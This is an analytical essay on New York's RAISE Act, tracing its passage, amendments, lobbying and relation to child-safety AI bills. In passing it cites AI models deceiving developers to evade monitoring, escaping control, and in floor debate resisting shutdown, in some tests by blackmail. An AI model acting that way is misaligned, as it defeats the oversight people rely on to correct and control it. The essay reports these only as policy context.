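# New York's RAISE Act and whether child-safety politics displaced frontier AI safety bills

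## What the RAISE Act is and what its survival is meant to show

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) is a New York State law on catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models. From 1 January 2027, the largest developers of these models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must publish a document describing how they assess and reduce those risks, and must follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their own internal use of the models. Every developer of such a model, whatever its revenue, must publish a basic report with each release and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 72 hours. A new unit of the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), administers the law. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first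 violation and up to $3 million for each later one. California enacted a similar law, SB 53, a little earlier, and Illinois has since become the third state to do so, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The bill needed almost 22 months to get from introduction to effect:

- 5 March 2025: Assemblymember Alex Bores introduces the bill. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduces the Senate version on 27 March.
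- 12 June 2025: The Senate passes it, after the Assembly, according to *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature* (2025).
- 19 December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs it, eight days after President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- 6 January 2026: Lawmakers introduce the amendments that they and Hochul agreed on at the signing.
- 11 March 2026: The amendments clear the second chamber. This date comes from AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, which credits a client alert by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright.
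- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the amendments.
- 10 November 2026: The state opens the portal where large developers must register, as reported in Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).
- 1 January 2027: The Act takes effect.

Hochul signed two bills because a New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will then pass a second statute changing it, known as a chapter amendment. Here the second statute repealed the whole article of law that the first had added and replaced it with a new article of the same name. Hochul used nearly all the time she had before signing the first bill, according to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, an account from IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. If she had done nothing until the end of the year, the bill would have died by pocket veto, without her having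 to reject it openly.

### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

Training sets a model's internal numbers, called weights, by running enormous amounts of data through it. This is done through multiplications and additions, and the Act counts these operations. The amended text on the New York State Senate's website defines a foundation model as one that learns from broad data, produces general output and adapts to many tasks. It becomes a frontier model once its training takes more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would take about 116 days to reach that number. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which train an existing model further, count toward the same total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

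Training compute is a convenient measure for legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. The Act can therefore cover a company that has begun training a model and intends to exceed the compute threshold. But compute is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, and nobody can tell from the number of operations whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen.

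Most of the heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, and the definition excludes risks from information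 that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere.

Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, which can be any of four events. Three involve actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer must report such deception even if nobody has been hurt.

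A chatbot that encouraged one teenager to self-harm would fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, however terrible the result. Frontier safety bills and child-safety bills can therefore apply to the same companies, and even the same model, while sharing almost no provisions.

### Why states wrote the rules

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. A US state may generally regulate business within its borders unless federal law overrides it (preemption). In the year to November 2026, the main attempts to do so were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these was a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) pointed out. Hochul presented the RAISE Act as a response to this gap, describing a shared benchmark with California "as the federal government lags behind" in a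 statement quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

A large state can also affect companies beyond its borders. The Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" even partly in New York, so a San Francisco company that offers its model in that state has to comply. Axios described California and New York as setting de facto national rules.

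The gap in federal law will probably remain for a while. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a Washington panel at which a Utah legislator said he was not confident that a comprehensive federal law would pass within twelve months, and a privacy advocate did not expect one to. The November 2026 midterms gave Democrats both houses of Congress, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says the states might still move faster than Congress.

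### The veto of SB 1047

On 29 September 2024, before the RAISE bill reached Hochul, California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier safety bill, SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced it in February 2024, and it had passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, take reasonable care against mass-casualty harms and hire an outside auditor every year.

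Newsom's objections in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) concerned the bill's design. He argued that a threshold based on size and cost could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be equally dangerous. He also complained that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, but that it had to rest on evidence.

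This was a bad sign for New York's RAISE bill. The June 2025 version used the same compute threshold, so Newsom's main complaint applied to it too, and the California votes had shown that a comfortable legislative majority did little to protect a bill the governor opposed. The outlook improved somewhat in September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that relies on disclosure. That gave Hochul a model for a compromise between vetoing RAISE and signing it as passed.

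Newsom's veto message does not mention children. The AI dangers it lists are threats to the democratic process, online privacy and critical infrastructure, along with misinformation, deepfakes and disruption of the workforce. Child-safety politics therefore played no visible part in SB 1047's failure, and the turn to children should not be blamed for every failed frontier safety bill. But one passage suggests how that turn could hurt such bills. Newsom contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the preceding 30 days, and harm to a child from a chatbot fits that description as well as almost any AI risk.

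### The turn to children and companion chatbots

AI lawmaking has since moved a long way towards that kind of harm, especially from companion chatbots, which simulate an ongoing personal relationship with the user. In 2025 New York began enforcing a law that requires operators of AI companions to remind users regularly that they are talking to a machine and to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. In October 2026 Hochul signed another law, which restricts emotionally manipulative and sycophantic replies to minors and takes effect on 1 June 2027. Child-safety bills are easier for legislators to defend because they address a harm that ordinary parents recognise, while frontier safety bills are meant to prevent disasters that have not happened. Child-safety laws may also be more likely to last, because the FRONTIER Act, a House bill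 that would limit what states can demand of frontier developers, would leave state protections for minors in place, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### Four ways the two kinds of bill might be related

Legislatures have limited hearing days, staff and attention, so some worry that child safety bills leave too little for frontier safety bills. The RAISE Act is the obvious counterexample because it passed anyway. How much its passage proves depends on what we would expect to see if child safety were crowding out frontier safety.

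| Relation | What happens to frontier safety bills | What else one would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | They fail, stall or turn into child-safety bills | Sponsors, committees or governors drop them while child-safety bills advance, and somebody involved connects the two |
| Dilution | They pass with less in them | Duties, penalties or coverage shrink during negotiation |
| Coexistence | They pass or fail for reasons of their own | Child-safety bills in the same session make no difference to the result |
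| Mutual support | They do better than they would have done alone | Child-safety groups lobby for them, or sponsors put both subjects in one bill |

Counting failed bills will not establish displacement, because most AI bills fail. The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That is a success rate of under 12 percent for AI bills of all kinds. Evidence of displacement would need to be either a markedly worse record for frontier safety bills or direct testimony that somebody gave up one bill for the sake of another.

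Individual cases can be hard to classify, too. Utah's HB 286, a 2026 bill by the Republican representative Doug Fiefia, would have made large developers publish a public safety plan and, for widely used chatbots that minors could foreseeably reach, a child protection plan. A House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which went no further (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). According to Keith, Fiefia withdrew it. In a tally, HB 286 would count as a frontier safety bill that failed while child safety was politically popular, even though it included child safety provisions and the known opposition came from Washington. If anything, it was an attempt to have the two causes support each other, which did not save the bill.

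The RAISE Act's survival is evidence against displacement only if child-safety politics threatened the bill. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release from the bill's two sponsors, identifies its opponents as tech lobbyists and venture capitalists who "spent millions" trying to kill or weaken it. In his statement on the signing, Bores also named President Trump and his donors. Neither sponsor complained there of losing time or votes to chatbot bills. The dates also limit what the Act can prove, since Hochul signed the chatbot law for minors about seven months after the RAISE amendments were final. Nor can an enacted law show whether legislators failed to introduce other frontier safety bills because they were busy with chatbots.

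Dilution of the RAISE bill counts as displacement only if child-safety politics caused it, for instance if Hochul had given up parts of the bill to get a chatbot law through, or if its supporters had left to work on children's bills and nobody remained to defend it. The reasons on record are different. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Axios, lobbyists argued that state laws should be uniform and negotiated changes that brought the text closer to California's. This record is not conclusive, because politicians do not usually write their trades into a memorandum. But anyone who blames child safety for the cuts needs evidence that industry pressure and the wish to match California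 do not already explain them.

A bill can lose its most important duties before it passes, and a list of enacted laws will still count it as a success. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, an analysis by a firm that tracks state legislation, found that California's language had replaced much of the text but that several important provisions remained. Whether the Act survived in substance depends partly on what it is compared with. It lost the June 2025 bill's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, that bill's term for mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. But unlike California's law, it has a dedicated office, and its reporting deadline is 72 hours rather than 15 days.

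## The bill the legislature passed in June 2025

Both chambers passed the bill's third version on 12 June 2025. The sponsors had amended the bill on 3 June and again on 9 June, according to *S 6953* (2025), a page on the state legislation tracker Open States. The passed version's main duties were tougher than those of the law that takes effect in 2027, but the sponsors had already given up a good deal of what they asked for in March.

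### Which models and companies the bill covered

A developer would first have had to work out whether it had a frontier model. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed, a model counted as one if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The developer estimated the cost itself but had to use the average published price of cloud computing in the United States when training began, so a company with cheap data centres could not use its own lower costs. Only the final training run counted, not experiments or failed attempts.

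The cost test could have excluded some models above the compute threshold. Chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second need about 28 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 operations, which costs $100 million at about $3.60 per chip-hour. At $2, the same run costs about $56 million, and the bill would not have applied. As computing became cheaper, the bill would have covered only increasingly large training runs.

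The bill also covered some models far below both thresholds. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a small model to reproduce a large model's answers to many prompts, or the probabilities the large model gave to each possible next word. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost, and a compute threshold alone would miss it. The bill therefore counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. This partly addressed Newsom's complaint about smaller models, but it did not cover those trained in other ways.

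The duties fell only on a "large developer", defined as a person or private organisation that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. Anyone with a full-sized frontier model had already spent that much, so the spending test only mattered for companies whose frontier models were all distilled. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a competitor's model would have had a frontier model but no duties under the bill. Universities were exempt for academic research, and a company that bought all the rights to a model took on the duties with it. The bill had no revenue test until Hochul's amendments added one.

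### What a large developer had to do

Most of the duties concerned critical harm. This meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm also had to come from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that, if a person did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. If a person misused the model, the harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and reasonable precautions could have prevented it.

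The bill required developers to implement a written safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. The protocol had to describe the developer's safeguards and cybersecurity, including defences against sophisticated attackers, and name senior staff responsible for compliance. It also had to explain in detail how the developer tested for unreasonable risk. Those tests had to consider whether somebody could misuse or modify the model, run it with more computing power, combine it with other software or use it to create another frontier model, and whether the model could evade its developer's or user's control.

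The developer then had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect such things as trade secrets and public safety, and send a copy to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. On request, both offices could see a version with only the redactions that federal law required. The developer also had to keep records of its tests, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, until five years after the model went out of use. It had to review the protocol every year.

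The bill defined "deploy" to include a company's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation or compliance with the law. A developer therefore could not avoid the duties by keeping a powerful model in-house.

The requirements described so far were mostly about documentation and disclosure. But the developer also had to implement appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it could not deploy a model if doing so would create such a risk. The bill did not define "unreasonable", and it created no licensing office to decide in advance. The developer would have judged the risk first, and a court might have reviewed that judgement if the Attorney General sued. A standard like this can adapt to new kinds of model better than a fixed list of tests. But a company could not know beforehand whether a court would agree with it, and vagueness was later one of Hochul's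 complaints about the bill.

If something went wrong, the developer had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General and the homeland security division. The clock started when it learned of a safety incident or of facts that gave it a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Actual critical harm was such an incident, and so were four other events if they provided demonstrable evidence that the risk of critical harm had increased:

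- a model autonomously doing something other than what a user had asked for
- theft, escape, inadvertent release or malicious use of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of the model

Unlike the amended Act, the bill would have required a developer to report stolen weights even if nobody had been hurt, as long as the theft showed increased risk.

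Only the Attorney General could enforce these duties. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one, ten times the present maximums. A court could also order the developer to stop the violation. The bill ruled out private lawsuits based on its provisions but did not change other laws, so injured people could still have sued under ordinary liability law.

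### What the sponsors had already removed

Audit and whistleblower duties were both in the bill at first, and both were gone by the time of the vote. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version that Gounardes introduced on 27 March, differed from the passed text in these ways among others:

| Subject | As introduced, March 2025 | As passed, June 2025 |
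|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Every year, with a published report | None |
| Employees who disclose risks | Protection from retaliation | No provision |
| Before training begins | Companies about to become large developers must publish a protocol | No duty before deployment |
| Models distilled from a frontier model | All count as frontier models | Only those above $5 million in compute cost |
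| Crimes by an AI model | Count if human intervention was "limited" | Count only if there was "no meaningful" human intervention |
| Misuse by a person | Counts if the developer made the harm substantially easier or more likely | Counts only if it passes the three-part test |
| Maximum penalty | 5 percent of the total compute cost of the developer's frontier models, then 15 percent | $10 million, then $30 million |
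| Federal contracts | Exempt where the duties strictly conflict with the contract | No exemption |

The audit was probably the most important loss. An outside firm would have seen the unredacted material, listed any violations it found, assessed the company's internal controls and signed the result. The employee provision would have helped because staff often know about a problem before anyone else does. It would have covered employees, contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers, even if the employer had broken no law. An employee who suffered retaliation could have received up to $10,000. The passed bill did prohibit knowingly false or materially misleading statements in the required documents, but without these two provisions, the Attorney General would have depended much more on the company's own account to discover them.

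The passed bill lowered the maximum penalties only for developers that had spent more than $200 million on compute for their frontier models. For a company that had spent $2 billion, the maximum for a first violation would have fallen from $100 million to $10 million. At exactly $200 million, the earlier version's maximums of 5 and 15 percent came to $10 million and $30 million, the same as in the passed bill, and developers that had spent less faced higher maximums than before.

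The sponsors also dropped two provisions meant to keep developers from avoiding liability. One would have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to its customers. The other would have let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid liability.

Most of the large changes helped developers, but some changes did not. The final version removed the exemption for federal contracts, added the homeland security division as a recipient of protocols and incident reports, and required tests of whether a model could evade control. Bores said he had narrowed and simplified the bill, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations*, which reported that industry still opposed it. After the session, he discussed on Capitol Pressroom's *Legislature wants safeguards on cutting-edge AI research* (2025) how amendments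 had curtailed the bill.

So the bill was weakened before Hochul had any say. The cuts give little reason to think child safety was the cause, since it is hard to see how removing an audit of bioweapon safeguards would have helped anyone pass a chatbot bill. The cuts reduced developers' costs and legal exposure, as one would expect from industry pressure or from sponsors who had watched SB 1047 fail with its own audit requirement.

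### The votes and the debate

The Senate passed the bill by 58 votes to 1, according to the official transcript, the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025). The only vote against came from Jeremy Cooney, a Democrat, so every Republican who voted was in favour. The sequence of actions on Open States shows that the Assembly passed the bill later that day, although *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature* gives the opposite order.

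Republicans also sponsored the bill, including Senator Tony Palumbo (BillTrack50, 2025) and Assembly member Josh Jensen (LegiPlex). Open States' *A 6453* (2025) lists 48 sponsors for the Assembly version but has no roll call showing how the Assembly vote split by party.

The Senate passed RAISE 58 to 1 without debate while working through a long list of bills at the end of its session. The bill immediately before it, on a property tax exemption in Nassau County, passed by the same margin. Senators were willing to argue about other bills that day, and questioned colleagues at length about prisons and gas heating. The vote on RAISE therefore shows that hardly any senators thought it worth opposing in public, rather than that they had great enthusiasm for it. That lack of opposition is useful to a sponsor but may not survive a serious fight.

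Only Gounardes spoke, to explain his vote. He said the bill was about the most expensive AI systems, whose own makers warned that they did not fully understand them, and not about everyday products. "I'm not talking about your chatbots," he said. He cited an opinion piece by Anthropic's chief executive from the week before, and described it as a call for government to require safety plans, guardrails and a plan for pulling the plug. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but this bill did not. Gounardes also claimed that the technology was already "fully capable" of creating chemical and biological weapons, but offered no evidence on the floor.

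The Assembly took more interest. Members questioned Bores for about 90 minutes, and some tested the bill's limits. Jake Blumencranz asked about a model that crashed a plane carrying 87 people, which would fall short of the 100 casualties in the bill's definition of critical harm. Bores replied that existing liability law would deal with such a crash afterwards, and that the bill was meant to make developers plan for the most extreme cases. He could have added that the crash might well have been reportable anyway, since a model autonomously killing 87 people would be good evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

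Brian Maher asked whether a company could face penalties because sorting names in a spreadsheet had a discriminatory effect. Bores said it could not, because a spreadsheet is not a frontier model and the bill had no provisions on bias.

Lester Chang raised a more basic objection. He could imagine AI being useful to scammers and thieves, but he did not "see deaths". If he was right, the bill had no purpose, since almost everything in it depended on mass casualties or enormous damage being a real possibility. Bores pointed to bioterrorism and to models that had resisted being shut down, in some tests by blackmail. The sponsors made the same case in releases on the New York State Senate website. One cited the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of research on AI risks, for the danger of losing control over general-purpose AI. Another linked to OpenAI's own safety report on its o3 and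 o4-mini models. This was evidence that experts and developers took the risks seriously, but not evidence of how likely a catastrophe was.

Other members asked why New York should act at all. Mary Beth Walsh suggested that a federal law would be better, and Bores agreed that it would be nice to have one. But waiting for one may have been risky. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* noted that Congress was then considering whether to block state AI laws.

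On the cost of compliance, Bores cited a memo from the bill's opponents that estimated the work at one full-time employee. The memo seems to be by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, which opposed the bill, rather than by a developer, so it doesn't show what the companies expected to spend.

An industry coalition opposed the bill but told legislators that it shared "the goal of ensuring the safe and equitable distribution" of AI innovations, according to Pluribus News. Groups worried about catastrophic risk were much more positive. *The RAISE Act*, in the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, said the bill could become the most significant state AI legislation in the country if Hochul signed it.

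How much opponents spent fighting the bill before June is unclear. The sponsors complained in December of millions in spending, but that was one side's accusation, made after six more months of lobbying, and it cannot be used as a figure for the spring. The super PAC's spending against Bores was separate and targeted him as a candidate.

### Before most of the year's chatbot controversies

The June vote came too early to be a good test of displacement, because legislators had not yet had to choose between frontier safety and a child-safety campaign at full strength. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in late August. The Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, and Newsom signed California's companion chatbot law in October.

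Still, legislators were already familiar with child-safety concerns about AI. In October 2024, a Florida mother had sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, over her son's death, and New York had passed its law on AI companions with the state budget in May 2025. Floor time was also scarce. *As New York legislature adjourns* reports that several AI bills came close to passage and that RAISE was the one that both chambers adopted before time ran out. If bills were competing for attention in those last days, RAISE's passage is some evidence against displacement, but the most obvious child-safety competitor, the companion law, had already passed.

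There are also small signs that the two causes helped each other. According to a New York State Senate release, Senator Kristen Gonzalez presented RAISE as part of a package that included measures to hold chatbots accountable, and Common Sense Media, an advocacy group focused on children and technology, joined her at the press conference. Gounardes told the Senate that he was not talking about chatbots, but he opened his public statement that day, the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), by asking whether parents would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags. He evidently thought that worry about children could help win support for a bill about bioweapons. It is unclear whether this gained him any votes, since he needed so few more.

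The governor's decision, months later, was a much better test of whether child-safety politics would displace the bill. The state constitution sets no deadline for sending the governor a bill that has passed, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, and the legislature did not deliver RAISE to Hochul until 9 December. By then the Raine lawsuit, the federal inquiry and California's chatbot law were all public. Newsom had also signed SB 53, so New York could no longer be the first state to require safety plans, as Gounardes had hoped it would be.

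## How the governor's amendments changed the bill

Once the legislature has passed an ordinary bill, a New York governor can only sign or veto it. But she can negotiate a chapter amendment by telling the sponsors which changes would persuade her to sign. According to MultiState, these changes can range from technical adjustments to a significant dilution of the bill.

This puts the governor in a strong position, because the sponsors have to choose between a weaker law and no law. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and the bill's 58 votes in the Senate were easily enough there. But New York's legislature very rarely overrides vetoes, and Democratic leaders would have had to override a Democratic governor who was about to run for re-election.

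The governor also has considerable control over the timing. The deadline for a decision starts only when she calls for the bill, which Hochul did not do until December. She then had ten days, not counting Sundays, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The bill's opponents therefore had six months to lobby her, while the sponsors had less than two weeks to respond to her proposal.

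The governor does take one risk, because she has to sign first. The June text was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after she signed it. If lawmakers had failed to pass the amendments, Hochul would have been left with the law she had objected to. But sponsors who broke such a deal could hardly expect another. Gounardes' spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press (2026) that missing the March date would mean "not doing our jobs correctly".

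### Who lobbied the governor

The most visible opponent was the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 for the year, according to state records cited in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. It had also spent over $100,000 since June on digital ads against RAISE and other New York bills. Its Google ads about RAISE cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than 6 million times. Some of its Facebook ads gave people a form letter to send to the governor's office.

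Two trade groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, asked Hochul to veto the bill. The Chamber of Progress told her the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale". Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying money on bills like RAISE, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

Tech:NYC, the city's tech industry group, asked for California's text instead of a veto. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) quotes its president, Julie Samuels, arguing that if New York adopted a similar framework, "we've just created a national standard". In *Tech:NYC Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act*, Samuels thanked Hochul and welcomed the coordination with California.

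Some investors supported the bill. The San Francisco Public Press counted 79 letters to legislators about it, of which 73 were supportive, including some from venture capital firms. Bores told Transformer that he had shown early drafts to the leading AI companies and that some groups had engaged with them in detail. He complained that certain Californian venture capital groups had declined to suggest changes to the bill and then spent money trying to defeat it.

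OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support when Hochul signed, and said it was good to have similar laws in two large states. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, still preferred a single federal standard but called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction", in a statement quoted by IAPP. By then the companies knew that the law would closely follow California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, so their support does not show that they would have accepted the June text. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund the super PAC that attacked RAISE.

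### From a rewrite to a compromise

In the second week of December, Hochul sent lawmakers a draft that crossed out the whole bill and replaced it with nearly verbatim language from SB 53. The journalist Issie Lapowsky first reported this in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. One of her sources described the governor's message as "Take it or leave it."

The sponsors did not want to accept Hochul's rewrite because they saw SB 53 as the minimum that New York should do. Route Fifty reported that, according to three unnamed people with knowledge of the talks, neither side seemed willing to move, and Hochul would probably veto the bill if the rewrite was her final offer. Her spokesperson did not directly address a possible veto.

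One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing the rewrite and vetoing the bill. Large developers already had to follow the same rules in California, so the rewrite would have added little except the New York Attorney General's power to punish violations. This probably helped the sponsors, since a veto threat has less force against people who think the rewrite is almost worthless. Hochul also had reasons to avoid a veto, since polling showed that 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the bill and a veto would have left her without a frontier safety law of her own.

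Bores and Gounardes negotiated with Hochul in the final week and got some of their provisions back. She signed the June text on 19 December. In her approval memo, she described the agreed changes as "certain clarifications" (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025), although they repealed the entire article and replaced it with a new one. The memo ends, "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

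Bores introduced the amendments in the New York State Assembly on 6 January 2026 as A9449, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and Gounardes introduced an identical bill, S8828, in the Senate. The amendments went to the Ways and Means Committee on 28 January, according to BillTrack50. They passed the second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a Wiley law firm alert.

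The governor signed the amendments eight days after the June text was due to take effect. The tougher June version therefore seems to have been in force for about a week, including its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. There is no sign that anyone tried to enforce it.

### What each side won

The table compares both New York texts with SB 53, using the SB 53 text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

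| Provision | June 2025 text | SB 53 | Final New York law | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage test | More than $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | Basic duties above 10^26 operations; heavier ones if revenue also exceeds $500 million | Same as SB 53 | Hochul |
| Distilled models | Count as frontier models above $5 million in compute cost | No special rule | No special rule | Hochul |
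| Harm threshold | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same as SB 53 | Hochul |
| Deployment ban | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None | None | Hochul |
| Reporting trigger | Critical harm, or any of four kinds of event that show increased risk of it | Certain actual harms, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows increased risk | Same as SB 53 | Hochul |
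| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | Sponsors |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Mostly Hochul |
| Oversight office | None; reports go to the Attorney General and the homeland security division | Existing Office of Emergency Services | New DFS office that can make rules | Both |

The sponsors' best result was on the reporting deadline. As in the June text, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the reporting period. Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline without the reasonable-belief test, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

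But Hochul won on what developers have to report, which arguably matters more. Developers no longer have to tell the state about stolen weights until the theft has led to death or injury, which may be too late to prevent a disaster. Gounardes' spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors had written the June text to close that loophole.

The same article describes the new reporting term as applying only after harm has occurred. That description is too narrow, because a model's deception of its developer can be reportable before anyone is hurt.

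It is harder to say whether the changes to the harm threshold made the bill stronger or weaker. The final law sets a lower number of casualties but requires them to come from one incident. It also covers fewer crimes by a model acting on its own. Arson, for example, could have counted under the June text but is not on the final law's list. But the final law adds harm from a model evading the control of its developer or user, whether or not the model commits a crime.

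Hochul's rewrite would have capped every penalty at $1 million, so the $3 million for later violations was a small gain for the sponsors. The final law also omits the June text's provision for court orders to stop violations.

Both sides could take credit for the new office. Gounardes cited it as an improvement on California's law, and Hochul mentioned it in her approval memo. The change also moved incident reports from the elected Attorney General to a department whose head the governor appoints. The Attorney General still brings the main enforcement cases.

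The sponsors also won two small wording changes to the rules for safety plans. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" various risks, whereas New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A company might comply with SB 53 by stating its general philosophy, but New York's wording calls for a description of specific practices. Because developers must follow their own plans, a more specific plan gives the Attorney General more to enforce, though this may lead companies to promise less.

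Some of the provisions Hochul took from California added duties that were not in the June text. Developers must publish a report with each new model, and large developers must regularly send the state a summary of risks from internal use.

The final law lacks the annual audit and the whistleblower protections because the sponsors dropped both before the June vote. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) wrongly lists them among the things the governor's amendments removed.

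### Three invented developers

The new coverage test is easier to judge with examples. Suppose that three companies offer their models in both states:

- Newlab has $20 million in annual revenue. It has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of $200 million.
- Bigco has $3 billion in annual revenue and has spent $1 billion on compute for several models of that size.
- Distillco has $30 million in annual revenue. It has spent $8 million on compute to train a small model on the answers of one of Bigco's models, using fewer than 10^25 operations.

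| Developer | June 2025 text | SB 53 | Final New York law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newlab | Full duties | Basic duties | Basic duties |
| Bigco | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |
| Distillco | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| Distillco, after 15 such models | Full duties | No duties | No duties |

Newlab benefits most from the amendments. Under the June text, it would have needed a safety protocol and appropriate safeguards, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under the final law, it does not need a safety plan. It has to publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. If it fails to do so, the Attorney General cannot seek the Act's civil penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers (Davis Polk, 2026).

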